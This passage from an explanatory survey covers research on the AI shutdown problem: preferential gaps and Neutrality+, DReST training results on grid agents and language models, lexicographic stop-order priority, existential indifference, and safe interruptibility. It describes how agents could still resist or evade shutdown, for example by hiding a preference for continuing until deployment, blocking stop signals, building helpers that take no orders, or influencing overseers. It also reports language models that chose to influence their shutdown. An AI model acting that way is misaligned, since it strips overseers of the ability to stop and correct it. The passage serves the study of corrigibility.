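The robot's lack of preference between short and long runs is what Thornley calls a *preferential gap*. It differs from indifference, in which an agent rates two options exactly equal, so the smallest improvement to one settles the choice. Thornley might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still choose at random if the mint had chocolate chips, although he would always take mint with chips over plain mint. His gap has limits, because he would choose pistachio if the mint had raisins. The robot's gap has no limits, so no improvement to a long run makes the robot prefer it to a short one.

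Numbers can't represent such preferences. The short run with three rooms would need the same value as both the long run with one room and the long run with three, but the robot prefers one of those long runs to the other. Its preferences are therefore incomplete, so Thornley's earlier theorem that agents with complete preferences will usually care about their shutdown button doesn't apply to it.

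### From choosing at random to leaving the button alone

Thornley argues that an agent that picks at random between short and long runs wouldn't necessarily resist half of its shutdowns, because outside training it never chooses between runs whose lengths are known for sure. Whatever it does, it might shut down early or late, and its actions change only the odds. A competent agent gives every possible length some chance, because under the standard rule for updating beliefs, no later evidence could raise a chance of exactly zero. Allowing and resisting shutdown are therefore both *lotteries* (sets of possible runs with a probability for each) over the same lengths.

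Thornley also expects that competent agents won't give anything up to shift probability between outcomes when they don't prefer any of them to another. For example, if a wheel picks a customer's ice cream flavour and the customer doesn't prefer any flavour on it, they won't pay the seller a dollar to bias the spin. He combines this condition with three others that extend POST from single runs to lotteries, and derives *Neutrality*, which means that the agent never gives anything up to shift probability from one length of run to another.

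His example is an agent that cares only about paperclips. Resisting shutdown uses up one paperclip's worth of effort.

| | Allow shutdown | Resist shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a short run | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Paperclips if the run is short | 1 | 0 |
| Paperclips if the run is long | 3 | 2 |
| Expected paperclips | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares its options separately for each length of time it could run. Resisting would leave it one paperclip worse off at either length, so it allows the shutdown. Since resisting nearly always uses some time or energy, Thornley expects neutral agents to allow shutdown in almost every situation.

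Neutrality gives no answer when each option is better at one of the lengths. An agent might earn its user $1 now, or invest and earn her $3 at the next step if it is still running. Spending the step on the quick dollar is better if the run is short, and investing is better if it is long. Thornley therefore derives a stronger condition, *Neutrality+*. The agent always chooses lottery X over lottery Y, where both cover the same finite set of lengths, if

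$$\sum_{l}u_l(X)>\sum_{l}u_l(Y)$$

Here u_l(X) is the expected utility of X if the run has length l. An ordinary expected-utility maximiser would multiply each term by the probability of that length, Pr(l | X). Neutrality+ leaves these probabilities out. The quick dollar scores 1 + 1 = 2 and the investment 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests.

The derivation starts from Neutrality and adds four assumptions:

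- Among runs of any one length, the agent meets the standard axioms of expected utility, so each length has its own utility function.
- These functions share a scale. If the agent is indifferent between a fair coin toss for "good short run or bad long run" and one for "bad short run or good long run", the step from bad to good counts equally at both lengths.
- Its preferences are transitive.
- If two lotteries have the same odds over lengths, the agent is indifferent between them exactly when it is indifferent after someone mixes each with the same third lottery.

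A lottery X may have a higher total than Y but a worse result at some lengths. To show that the agent still prefers X, Thornley constructs a slightly worse version of X and moves small amounts of utility from the lengths where it beats Y to the lengths where it falls short. The agent is indifferent to each transfer. After enough transfers, the adjusted lottery is at least as good as Y at every length and better at one, so by Neutrality the agent prefers it to Y. By transitivity, the agent also prefers X to Y.

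Such an agent acts like a person who is certain that nothing they do can change their chance of dying at any moment. That person would still save for next year but wouldn't spend anything on staying alive. The agent can know the true odds of being stopped and still ignore them. Developers can choose how much weight it gives to each run length. If an extra dollar in a short run counts for as much as 50 cents in a long one, the agent acts as though short runs were half as likely as long ones. Utility indifference, by contrast, gives an agent no reason to prepare for a stop.

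### Training with a reward that shrinks

DReST, short for "discounted reward for same-length trajectories", is the training method for POST. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, tested it on simulated agents that collect coins on a small grid. Each grid has a button that delays shutdown. The agent plays the same grid many times in a row, and on the i-th run its reward for collecting a coin of value v is

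$$r=\lambda^{\,a-\frac{i-1}{k}}\times\frac{v}{m}$$

The constant λ lies between 0 and 1, a is the number of earlier runs of the length the agent has now chosen, and k is the number of lengths available. If every length had come up equally often, each would have occurred (i − 1)/k times by now, so the exponent measures how far the agent has overused the chosen length. The divisor m is the largest total value the agent could collect in a run of that length.

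Take four runs with λ = 0.9 and two lengths, and suppose the agent always collects everything it can.

| Choice of length | Rewards | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Short every time | 1, 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 | 3.70 |
| Fair coin toss each time (average) | 1, 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 4.01 |
| Short, long, short, long | 1, 1.05, 1, 1.05 | 4.11 |

Alternating earns the most reward, but the agent can't alternate because it has no memory of earlier runs and every run looks the same. The best it can do is choose at random. Thornley and colleagues prove that any policy that maximises expected reward over a series of two or more runs gets the maximum score for both neutrality and usefulness.

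*Neutrality* as a score is the entropy of the agent's choice of length, which measures how unpredictable that choice is:

$$\text{neutrality}=-\sum_{l}\Pr(l)\log_2\Pr(l)$$

With two lengths it runs from 0, if the agent always picks the same one, to 1, if it picks each half the time. *Usefulness* is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, judged against the best possible result for the length it has chosen:

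$$\text{usefulness}=\sum_{l}\Pr(l)\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[C\mid l]}{\max\mathbb{E}[C\mid l]}$$

C is the value of the coins collected. Suppose an agent can reach a coin worth 2 in a short run, or one worth 4 if it first presses the delay button. It presses the button a quarter of the time. It always gets the coin in a short run but misses it half the time in a long run. Its neutrality is 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 0.415, or about 0.81, and its usefulness is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 2/4 = 0.875.

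### Coins on a grid

Thornley and colleagues' main grid has three coins, worth 1, 2 and 3, and a run lasts four steps, or eight if the agent presses the button. They trained ten agents on it with DReST and ten with an ordinary reward for coins, each for 131,072 runs. The agents were very simple, each storing its policy as a table instead of a neural network. The ordinary agents almost always pressed the button, and scored 0.199 for neutrality and 0.936 for usefulness. The DReST agents pressed it about half the time, and scored 0.995 for neutrality and 0.900 for usefulness. They learned to collect coins about as quickly as the ordinary agents.

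The divisor m may be unknown in real work, so the researchers removed it and varied the value of one coin from 0.01 to 100, with the other fixed at 1. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 for values between 0.1 and 10. An agent that scores 0.5 can still choose one length about 89% of the time, but Thornley and colleagues argue that this is random enough, because someone who is willing to settle a matter with a biased coin when they could simply choose has no reason to give anything up to make the coin more biased.

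These agents were trained and tested on the same grid. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) instead trained neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 new ones, none of which was a rotated or mirrored copy of a training grid. It used two common training algorithms, PPO and A2C, for 100 million steps each.

| Agent | Usefulness on new grids | Neutrality on new grids |
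|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.742 | 0.769 |

The DReST agents' higher usefulness surprised Cullen and colleagues. The ordinary agents did better on the training grids, so the researchers suspect that choosing randomly kept the DReST agents from memorising particular layouts.

### Language models and choices under uncertainty

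An agent's neutrality between guaranteed run lengths matters only if it carries over to choices between different odds of each length, because those are the choices in which it could resist being stopped. Cullen and colleagues first tested this with Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model that they had trained on written descriptions of the coin task. They offered it a way to influence a human overseer that would raise its expected reward but lower its reward at each run length. A model with ordinary training took the offer in 91% of 100 scenarios, compared with 47% for the DReST model.

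The team later ran a larger version with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The training set had 2,048 prompts from 40 kinds of task. Each prompt offered a best and a worst short run, and a best and a worst long run. On 500 prompts about new kinds of task, training lowered Qwen's average probability of choosing a long run from 0.995 to 0.487, and Llama's from 0.789 to 0.502. Both models almost never chose the worst runs.

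Another 500 prompts offered only options with uncertain lengths, which had not appeared in either model's training. One option did not change the odds of shutdown. The other made a long run more likely and raised the expected score, but gave a lower score for any given length.

| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of influencing shutdown | 0.620 | 0.297 | 0.418 | 0.227 |
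| Share of prompts where influencing was the likeliest answer | 0.594 | 0.006 | 0.530 | 0.000 |

So the training carried over only in part. A fully neutral agent would never choose to influence its shutdown here, but if the models sampled their answers from these probabilities, Qwen would still do so about 30% of the time and Llama more than 20% of the time.

On control prompts, Qwen favoured influencing the shutdown when that improved its score at each length, was close to indifferent when it made no difference, and leaned slightly against it when it lowered the score, as Neutrality predicts. Llama was reluctant even when influencing the shutdown would have improved its score at each length. It may have learned something closer to "leave shutdown alone", which is safe in this test but isn't the trait in Thornley's argument. Both models picked from a list of labelled answers, so they didn't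 have to work out how to resist shutdown or actually do it.

### What the agent gives up

In the example with coins worth 2 and 4, an agent that always presses the delay button collects 4, while a perfectly neutral agent collects 3 on average. Both score 1 for usefulness because the measure compares each run only with others of the same length. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that expected coins would be closer to the ordinary meaning of usefulness, but to score high on that measure, an agent would have to prefer longer runs, which is the preference they want to avoid.

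Thorstad focuses his criticism on this loss in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. In his grid, a run lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses the button, and only the longer run leaves time to collect both coins. An ordinary agent learns to press the button, but a neutral agent presses it half the time. It would do the same if the longer run offered a thousand coins, so the loss has no upper limit. He compares its reasoning to that of a tax dodger who argues that he will be richer for not paying whether or not he ends up in jail, forgetting that paying makes jail less likely.

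Thornley discusses a similar case, in which a shady character offers to protect a parked car for $10. The owner might refuse, reasoning that she will be $10 better off whether or not someone smashes her windscreen. This reasoning is mistaken only because she would rather pay and keep the windscreen than save $10 and lose it. A POST agent has no corresponding preference for a long run over a short one, so its reasoning is not mistaken by its own standards. It may still perform poorly for the people it works for, who may well prefer the long run.

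In Thornley's example, an agent can earn its user $1 by honest work, with a 1% chance of being shut down at the next step, or steal $2, with a 99% chance of being shut down. If it isn't shut down, it earns another $100. Work therefore brings in $100 on average and theft only $3. An agent that is neutral about how long it runs still steals, losing $97 on average, because theft brings in a dollar more than work whether or not the agent is shut down.

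His main reply is that people can shut the agent down and retrain it. If they teach it to count theft as worth 0 instead of 2, it works honestly. They can repeat this for each kind of recklessness they discover, since the agent won't fight the correction. That is an advantage over an agent that resists, but the retraining comes only after someone has suffered the first theft. Thorstad's grid also leaves out the owner, who could lengthen the run whenever she thought the extra coins were worth having. But she can't get a neutral agent to try to avoid giving people a reason to stop it.

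### Ways a neutral agent could still resist

Neutrality+ can lead an agent to strange conclusions because it makes the agent consider how each action would turn out in a long run, even if that action makes a long run very unlikely. In one of Thornley's cases, an agent reasons that if it resisted shutdown and was still running afterwards, it would have to be powerful, so it could expect to make 10 paperclips at the next step instead of 2. If the short and long runs are weighted equally, the agent resists, because resisting scores 0 + 10 = 10 and allowing shutdown scores 1 + 3 = 4.

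Thornley thinks such cases will cause little trouble. He argues that an agent that allowed shutdown and was still running would also have reason to expect good results, because people had apparently decided to let it continue. And if surviving after a serious fight is evidence of power, surviving after a token effort is stronger evidence. In his example, the agent expects 11 paperclips if it makes a token effort and gets a long run, so it prefers that option, although the effort raises the chance of a long run only from 0.1 to 0.1001. This kind of evidence also matters less as the agent learns how powerful it is. These replies depend on which inferences future agents will draw, and the second still leaves an agent that tries, if only feebly, to resist shutdown.

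Neutral agents may also try to "manage the news". Suppose a coin toss will decide whether an agent can earn an extra 3 points in a long run. Before the toss, the agent can build a robot that will block its shutdown only if the toss goes well. The short run is worth 2 either way. But the robot increases the share of long runs in which the toss went well, which raises the average value of a long run from 2.5 to 3.33, so the agent builds it. This resembles the arm that presses the button after a bad toss under utility indifference.

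Thornley replies that the agent must bind itself before the toss, since afterwards it would have no reason to give anything up to resist, and that binding itself uses resources. But with equal weights, the agent would give up as much as 0.42 points at the first step to build this robot, so a trivial loss would not deter it.

An agent might also block its shutdown by accident. Thornley imagines one that builds a paperclip factory in the most convenient place, which happens to be on top of its only off switch. The agent uses no resources to resist shutdown, so Neutrality doesn't rule this out. Several off switches in different places would make such an accident unlikely.

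Helper agents are a more serious problem. A neutral agent will create other agents if they help it at each length of run, and POST doesn't guarantee that those agents will be neutral. Thornley points out that the easiest way for an agent to make a helper is to copy itself, and the copy would be neutral too. Making a capable helper that isn't neutral would probably require new training, which people could watch for. This is less reassuring if an agent can hire a ready-made helper from someone else.

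### Whether the trait would last

Incomplete preferences can expose an agent to a "money pump", a series of trades after which it has paid for something it could have had for nothing. A capable agent might notice this and fill the gaps in its preferences, which could include its lack of preference between short and long runs. Thornley answers with McClennen's idea of resolute choice, under which an agent trained to stick to its plans avoids the loss and has no need to change its preferences. The safeguard against resistance to shutdown then depends partly on this second trained disposition, which the DReST experiments haven't tested.

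Thornley also expects POST to be easier to instil than good values. A developer can count the steps in a run and reward the agent accurately, but it is much harder to judge whether the agent did what people wanted. POST is also simple, and simple traits may carry over better to new situations. Cullen and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis they have yet to test, and accept that if POST proves as hard to instil as good values, it will be a poor safeguard for cases where training fails to instil those values.

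More capable agents could also undermine the training. DReST works because the agent can't tell which run it is on. A model that picked up clues about its earlier choices could alternate between short and long runs and earn 4.11 in the example above instead of 4.01. It would then be choosing run lengths on a schedule instead of at random.

### If the agent already values running

If DReST succeeds with a vacuum cleaner that gains c = 1 from every step of running, the value it places on running will no longer affect its choices about the button. It collects 5c in a five-step run whether or not it tampered, so c cancels out when it compares the two, and any loss from tampering is enough to make it leave the button alone. Neither DReST nor utility indifference requires anyone to know c, but utility indifference requires the designer to edit the robot's utility function, while DReST only requires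 rewarding its behaviour.

However, if a robot already prefers long runs, training has to remove that preference first, and it may only teach the robot to hide it. A robot that wanted to run for years and understood what its trainers were looking for would have good reason to choose at random until they deployed it, and it would get the same neutrality score as a robot with no preference. The experiments don't address this, because none started with a model trained to value its own continuation.

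POST also covers only preferences about how long a run lasts. Thornley says that developers must avoid agents that value resisting shutdown for its own sake, because such agents don't see resistance as a drawback. The same difficulty arises with a robot that values having many copies of itself. Two runs of equal length can leave different numbers of copies behind, so the robot could satisfy POST and still prefer the run that leaves more.

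The definition of shutdown creates another gap. Thornley doesn't want a neutral robot to walk in front of cars, so he suggests defining shutdown as receiving a particular signal. A collision then doesn't count as shortening the run, and the robot can take care to avoid one. But removing the battery without sending the signal doesn't count as shortening the run either, so the robot may also take care to avoid an owner who tries to do that. The definition also doesn't make the robot power down once the signal arrives. The run counts as equally long whether the robot obeys the signal or ignores it and carries on, so a robot with c = 1 could prefer to ignore it.

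## Ranking a stop order above every other goal

A robot that doesn't care how long it runs can still ignore an order to stop. A more direct remedy is to let it keep valuing running but make obedience count for more. After the third room, the robot vacuum cleaner would still gain 0.6 points from every further step, but it would forgo those points and stop when its owner told it to.

### A penalty for disobeying

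The simplest version takes W points from the robot if it disobeys a stop order. Whether that penalty is enough depends on how far ahead the robot looks. (The worked numbers in this section are illustrative and don't come from published work.) Suppose W is 100 and each further step is worth 0.6 points. Without discounting, 167 steps are worth 100.2 points, so the robot disobeys if it looks more than 166 steps ahead. With a discount factor of 0.9, all its future steps together are worth only 6 points, so a W of 7 is enough.

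Disobeying can also bring gains other than running time. If a new job worth 50 points turns up just before the order, a W of 7 is far too small. The designer therefore needs an upper limit on everything the robot could gain by disobeying, including gains nobody has thought of.

Benavoli and colleagues argue that a fixed bonus for obeying has to exceed the largest difference in value between two ways of doing a task. When the robot has several tasks, these differences add up, so the bonus must grow with the number of tasks. An infinite bonus doesn't help, because adding the value of one clean room or three to infinity gives the same total, and the robot could no longer tell good work from bad.

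### Strict priority

Benavoli and colleagues' solution is to keep two separate scores. The first is 1 if the robot follows the person's instruction about shutdown and 0 if it doesn't. The second is the value of the robot's work. The robot compares options by the first score and uses the second only to break ties. This is called a *lexicographic* ordering because words in a dictionary are sorted the same way, by first letter and then by second letter when the first letters match.

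| Owner's instruction | Stop | Clean one room | Clean three rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Stop" | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 3) |
| "Carry on" | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 3) |

The robot stops in the first row and cleans three rooms in the second row. Replacing the 3 with a million changes neither choice. Any value the robot places on continuing to run belongs in the second score, so the designer doesn't have to know how large that value is.

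Ordinary utilities are Archimedean, meaning that enough small gains outweigh any large one. Giving stop orders strict priority makes the robot's utilities *non-Archimedean*, because no number of clean rooms can outweigh obeying a single stop order.

Benavoli and colleagues argue that a safe system must meet two further requirements when learning what people want. It must be uncertain about their preferences, as in the off-switch game, and it must allow for those preferences to be incomplete. For example, an owner may be unable to rank a quiet house against a clean one. If she has to choose, she may pick one today and the other tomorrow. A robot that assumes she can always rank her options will treat the reversal as an error, and so have less reason to defer to her. Benavoli and colleagues prove that deferring to a rational person is never the worse choice if she can answer that two options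 are incomparable. POST also relies on incomplete preferences, but they are the agent's rather than the person's.

They would build the top score into the robot and have it learn only the second from people's choices. If the robot had to learn both scores from data that left out whether the person had asked for a shutdown, it would learn whichever answer was more common and apply it every time.

Telling current language models to rank a stop order first doesn't reliably work. Benavoli and colleagues note that in the shutdown-script experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, most models resisted shutdown more often when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. The system prompt holds the developer's standing instructions and is supposed to take priority over the user's messages. Benavoli and colleagues leave the question of how to implement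 a true lexicographic ranking for future work.

### Five ranked objectives

Nayebi ranks five objectives instead of two:

1. Deference: the agent proposes an action and waits for approval, instead of acting at once or switching itself off.
2. Switch access: it doesn't change the chance that people can shut it down.
3. Truthfulness: everything it tells them is true.
4. Caution: its move leaves a range of other goals as achievable as they were before.
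5. The task itself, with a reward that can't exceed a fixed limit.

Nayebi calls the ranking lexicographic, but the agent maximises a weighted sum:

$$U=\alpha_1U_1+\alpha_2U_2+\alpha_3U_3+\alpha_4U_4+\alpha_5U_5$$

Suppose the weights are 7 for deference, 5 for switch access, 4 for truthfulness, 3 for caution and 1 for the task. Deference and truthfulness score +1 or −1, switch access and caution score 0 or −1, and the task scores between −1 and 1. A robot that waits for approval leaves the switch alone, so it scores at least 7 − 4 − 3 − 1 = −1, even if it lies, has the largest possible side effects and fails at its task. A robot that acts without asking scores at most −7 + 4 + 1 = −2, so waiting scores higher whatever else happens.

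Nayebi proves the general case for a one-round version of the off-switch game. If the gaps between the weights are large enough, the best policy is to always defer to the person, keep the switch working, tell the truth, have the least possible impact, and do the task as well as possible within those limits. Unlike the robot in the original game, an agent following this policy defers even when it is certain of its plan and the person often makes mistakes.

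The ranking still relies on a finite penalty. An otherwise honest and careful robot loses 14 points by bypassing its owner, since its deference score falls from +7 to −7. If the designer misjudged the limit on the task reward and an action was really worth 15, the robot would take it without asking. The value the robot places on running must also stay within that limit.

A second theorem allows for errors in training. With the weights above, the chance of a failure in one round is at most 2.33 × (p + 4m). Here p is how far the agent's plan falls short of the best one, and m is the largest error in its learned score across all possible situations, including those unlike anything in training. If both are 0.01, the limit is about 12%, but developers cannot measure m directly.

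### Why many rounds are harder

Nayebi extends the result to many rounds, assuming that every sub-agent inherits the same five objectives. The proof requires each rule's advantage to exceed anything that later rounds could change, which excludes a robot that breaks a rule now for later rewards. According to Nayebi, suitable weights exist only for discount factors below a limit of at most 1/3. For more patient agents he suggests capping the rewards, but he doesn't work out how.

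The limit is in fact lower. The advantage of caution is always less than its weight, α₄. The first three weights are larger than α₄, so later rounds can change the total by more than 2 × 4α₄, multiplied by γ/(1 − γ) for discounting. The proof therefore needs

$$\alpha_4>8\,\alpha_4\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma},\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \gamma<\frac{1}{9}$$

Larger weights don't help, because they increase both sides. A vacuum cleaner this short-sighted, with c = 0, wouldn't start cleaning the three rooms. Errors also matter far more over many rounds. With γ = 0.1, going from one round to ten multiplies the limit on the chance of failure by more than a billion.

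The proof doesn't cover more patient agents, and there is reason to doubt that they would behave well. With the weights above, an honest robot that defers earns 7 + 4 = 11 points a round before counting its task. Suppose a robot that is off scores 0, γ is 0.9, and the owner will switch the robot off if it asks for approval this round but wouldn't do so in any later round. Waiting for approval earns 11 in total. Bypassing her earns −11 this round, even with the full penalties for disabling the switch and for side effects, followed by 11 in every later round, which is worth 99 after discounting. The robot therefore bypasses her, because the points it can earn by deferring in later rounds bring its total to 88.

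Deference in this sense also means asking before every action. If an agent works for hours, somebody has to approve each step, which removes much of the reason for delegating the job.

Nayebi also considers agents that an attacker has modified, and shows that no program can tell, for every such agent, whether it will ever break the rules. His proof uses an agent that misbehaves only if some other program finishes running. Predicting that agent's behaviour would mean solving the halting problem, which no program can do in general. Nayebi argues that checking a limited number of steps is feasible, but the test in his proof passes any agent with an estimated failure rate below a quarter, so an agent that failed one time in ten would usually pass.

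### Tiny changes in the chance of obeying

If obeying a stop order has strict priority, later rewards for working or continuing to run can't outweigh it, however patient the agent is. Strict priority becomes difficult when compliance is uncertain. In Benavoli and colleagues' model, the robot's choice determines whether it complies, but a real robot's receiver can fail, and almost anything the robot does will slightly change the odds that it complies.

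| Option before any order arrives | Chance of obeying a later order | Points for work |
|---|---|---|
| Clean three rooms | 0.9990 | 10 |
| Stay near the owner and test the receiver | 0.9991 | 0 |

With a penalty of 100 for disobeying, the better odds from testing the receiver are worth only 0.01 points, so the robot cleans instead. If its top priority is to maximise the chance of obeying, it tests the receiver, even if that improves the chance by only one in a billion. Cleaning then affects its choice only when two options give exactly the same chance of obeying, which may almost never happen. A more capable robot could stockpile and guard spare receivers, much as Holtman feared that an agent with too high a penalty might prepare for giant meteorites.

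Benavoli and colleagues recognise this problem for moral rules in general. A robot that ranks "do not kill" above everything else might refuse to drive anywhere, because every journey carries some risk of a fatal accident. They think a stop order is easier to handle because its meaning is relatively clear and people can prepare for its effects. When an aircraft's autopilot shuts down, for example, a qualified pilot takes over. This helps with the worry that stopping may be dangerous, but not with the choice in the table, where the robot knows what the order would mean and is unsure only whether it will be able to carry it out.

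A better reply is that the priority should govern what the robot does now, not how likely it is to obey in future. Similarly, a person can keep their promises without spending their life making it ever more certain that they will keep the next one. The robot checks at each step whether a stop order is in force, and stops if one is. Otherwise it chooses by the value of its work, so in the case shown in the table, it cleans. This resembles resolute choice, with the resolution built into the ranking.

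Ranking a stop order above every other goal doesn't restrict what the robot does before an order arrives. Resolute choice has the same gap if it covers only the stop itself. The robot can run its motor loudly whenever its owner starts to speak, or move to a room that the signal doesn't reach, without disobeying anyone. It can also start a helper that takes no orders. Nayebi agrees that obedience at every step does not address sub-agents or a gradual loss of oversight.

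A designer could add rules against such acts, but this brings back the problem of small risks. Nayebi represents the loss of human control as a number from 0 to 1. Each action raises the number by an amount that the designer sets according to the action's risk. A corrigible agent may never choose an action that raises the expected number more than doing nothing would. Taken literally, this rule permits only actions whose risk is set at exactly zero. If the designer tolerates a small risk at each step, the risks can add up over a long run, and somebody has to decide how much loss of control to accept for the sake of the work.

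The robot also has to judge whether an order is in force. Suppose it hears "stop" and thinks there is a 1% chance that the voice is its owner's and not the television's. If any chance is enough to make it stop, the television can keep it idle. If the chance has to pass some threshold, a robot that values running benefits from a low estimate. Benavoli and colleagues avoid this question by assuming that the robot receives the instruction correctly and that people make mistakes only about the task, never about whether they want a shutdown.

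### Leaving continuation out of the plan

Strict priority leaves the robot with a reason to avoid orders because stopping still makes it worse off. Mao (2026), in *Existential Indifference*, proposes an agent that has no such reason. Take two states of the world, s and s′, that are identical except that the agent is running in one and not in the other. The agent is existentially indifferent if

$$U(s)-U(s')=G(s)-G(s')$$

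where U is its utility and G measures how far it has achieved its goal. For the vacuum cleaner, this means that c = 0.

The definition still allows the agent to value continuation as a means, though not as an end. In Mao's example, an AI whose goal is to preserve human knowledge may resist a shutdown it considers unjustified because stopping would set back that goal. Mao therefore adds the "Truncated Self-Reference Constraint", which lets the agent consider which actions serve its goal but bans "I continue to exist" as a variable in its planning. Mao argues that this is safer than a preference for stopping, since a strong enough reason can outweigh a preference but not a prohibition built into the planner. The prohibition has to come from the agent's design and outside monitoring, because an agent that valued its own indifference would have a reason to resist changes to that indifference.

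Mao also raises the most serious objection to the ban. A capable planner could bring continuation back under another name, such as "task continuity" or "resource availability", and the ban would never apply. The vacuum cleaner could plan for the third room to be clean at noon without considering whether it will still be running then. If nothing else cleans that room, the plan can succeed only if nobody switches the vacuum cleaner off first.

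Mao suggests banning any variable that changes with the agent's operating status, whatever its name. For a cleaning robot, that includes whether the floor is clean tomorrow and how much charge is in the battery, so the ban would prevent the robot from planning its work. A narrower ban could be evaded by renaming a variable. Thornley's Neutrality+ is more precise because it leaves out only the agent's effect on how long it is likely to run. Mao offers no proof that the ban would survive an agent's self-improvement, and calls this the central open problem for the proposal.

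None of the paper's experiments tests the ban. Mao collected 600 self-descriptions from six language models and scored their wording, for example by how often a model referred to its own future. He also trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on 500 passages in which an AI accepts its own impermanence. Its self-descriptions then moved towards that style on all five measures. On one measure, which compares a text with forward-looking and accepting examples, the score fell from 0.728 to 0.567. After training on passages about wanting to persist, the score was 0.746.

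These results show that a model can learn to write about itself as though it didn't mind ending. Mao doesn't claim that the trained model became indifferent, and nobody in these experiments gave a model a stop order or a plan that depended on its staying on. He also accepts that a system that had learned to hide a preference for continuing could produce the same output as one that had lost it. The case for the ban is therefore still conceptual, and the relabelling objection fully applies to it.

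## Controls that stop an agent without its cooperation

The remedies described so far work only if the agent turns out as its designers intended. Removing a robot vacuum cleaner's battery stops it regardless of how its training went, as long as the owner can reach the robot and the battery is its only source of power.

In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Oren Perez bases an argument about regulation on this difference. He argues that engineers can't yet ensure from inside an agent that it will stop, and that a law can't make an agent reliably disposed to stop just by requiring it. Even a firm instruction to allow shutdown is only another consideration affecting what the model does. Regulation must therefore limit what a system can do before anyone needs to stop it, and must also act from outside, through controls that the agent can't alter, disable or get around.

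In current language-model agents, the model itself only produces output. To send an email, for example, it writes a request, and an ordinary program with access to the email account carries it out. Whatever the model writes, people can stop that program by conventional means, such as closing the account. This is true only while they control the program, the accounts and the machines. Each type of external control assumes something different about where the agent runs.

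| Control | Who acts | How fast it works | If nobody acts | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overriding actions | A supervisor or an automatic trigger | Within a step | The agent carries on | The agent's actions pass through something the supervisor controls |
| Withdrawing permissions and accounts | The organisation using the agent, or the services it relies on | When a service next checks the permission | The agent carries on | The agent needs those services to act |
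| Removing computing power | Whoever runs the machines or supplies their electricity | At once, on those machines | The agent carries on | Somebody knows which machines the agent is using |
| Letting permission expire | Nobody | When the current permission runs out | The agent stops | The agent runs on machines or services that check the permission |

### Overriding the agent's actions

An override replaces an agent's chosen action with another. A person might take over a robot vacuum cleaner by remote control and drive it to its dock, or a sensor might halt it at the top of the stairs. Automatic triggers matter because a person may react too slowly. Perez gives the example of an agent that sells off an investment portfolio faster than its owner can read the confirmations. Kolt (2025) warns more generally in *Governing AI Agents* that conventional enforcement might not work on agents that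 operate at unprecedented speed and scale.

An agent that is still learning can also learn the wrong behavior from being overridden. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when the robot is out in the rain, a person shuts it down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. Going out for a box is therefore worth only 0.5 on average, which gives the robot a reason to stay indoors even though its owner would rather have the boxes brought in. Another agent might learn to disable its stop button or to seek interruptions. Deleting the interrupted episodes from an agent's training data is likely to introduce a bias too.

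Orseau and Armstrong's solution treats an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own policy instead of an event in its surroundings. In state s, the agent takes action a with probability

$$\theta\,I(s)\,\pi_{\text{INT}}(a\mid s)+\big(1-\theta\,I(s)\big)\,\pi(a\mid s)$$

Here π is the policy the agent has learned, and π_INT is the policy it follows when interrupted, such as driving to its dock. In the simplest case, I(s) is 1 if somebody has pressed the button and 0 otherwise. The number θ is the probability that a press takes effect. An agent is *safely interruptible* if θ can rise towards 1 while π still approaches the policy that would be best if nobody ever interrupted the agent again.

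Some learning algorithms already have this property. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard methods, both keep an estimate Q(s, a) of what each action is worth in each state. After every step, they move that estimate towards a target made up of the reward r and the discounted value of the next state, s′:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r+\gamma\,Q(s',a'_{\text{taken}})$$

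Q-learning uses the best action available in the next state, whether or not the agent takes it, while Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes.

Suppose the vacuum cleaner reaches the nursery door, where cleaning is worth 10 and returning to the dock is worth 0. Half the time, the owner overrides it and sends it back. Ignoring discounting, a robot using Q-learning values the door at 10, because it could have cleaned the room. A robot using Sarsa values the door at 5, the average of 10 and 0. If the kitchen is worth 6, the Sarsa robot learns to go there instead, so its owner no longer interrupts it.

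Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa isn't. A small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible. When somebody interrupts the agent, the update uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the one the override forced on it. They also prove a weaker form of the result for an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate.

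The proofs require the agent to keep trying every action in every state, which constant overrides would prevent. The button must therefore sometimes fail while the agent is learning. On one schedule that satisfies the proof for Q-learning, a press at step t takes effect with probability 1 − 1/log t, or about 93% after a million steps. A designer can choose a schedule that keeps this probability closer to 1, but then the agent explores less in states where people interrupt it.

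The protection also covers only interruptions that work by changing the agent's actions. If the owner carries the robot to another room, she changes its state, and Q-learning does learn from that. A safely interruptible agent also doesn't learn that it was doing something wrong. Orseau and Armstrong assume that its reward already describes the task correctly. If the owner sends the robot away from the nursery because a baby is asleep there, and its reward doesn't account for babies, the robot will keep coming back.

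They leave open whether policy-search methods, which adjust the policy directly, can be made safely interruptible. Developers commonly use such methods to train language models with reinforcement learning, so the result may not carry over to the agents that companies now deploy. Scheduled interruptions, such as an hour-long pause at 2 a.m. every night, are another open problem. An agent should prepare for these, but one that acts as though nobody will interrupt it again has no reason to save its work. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) considers groups of agents that people can interrupt separately, and notes that interruptions may change the joint policy the group learns.

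### Withdrawing permissions and accounts

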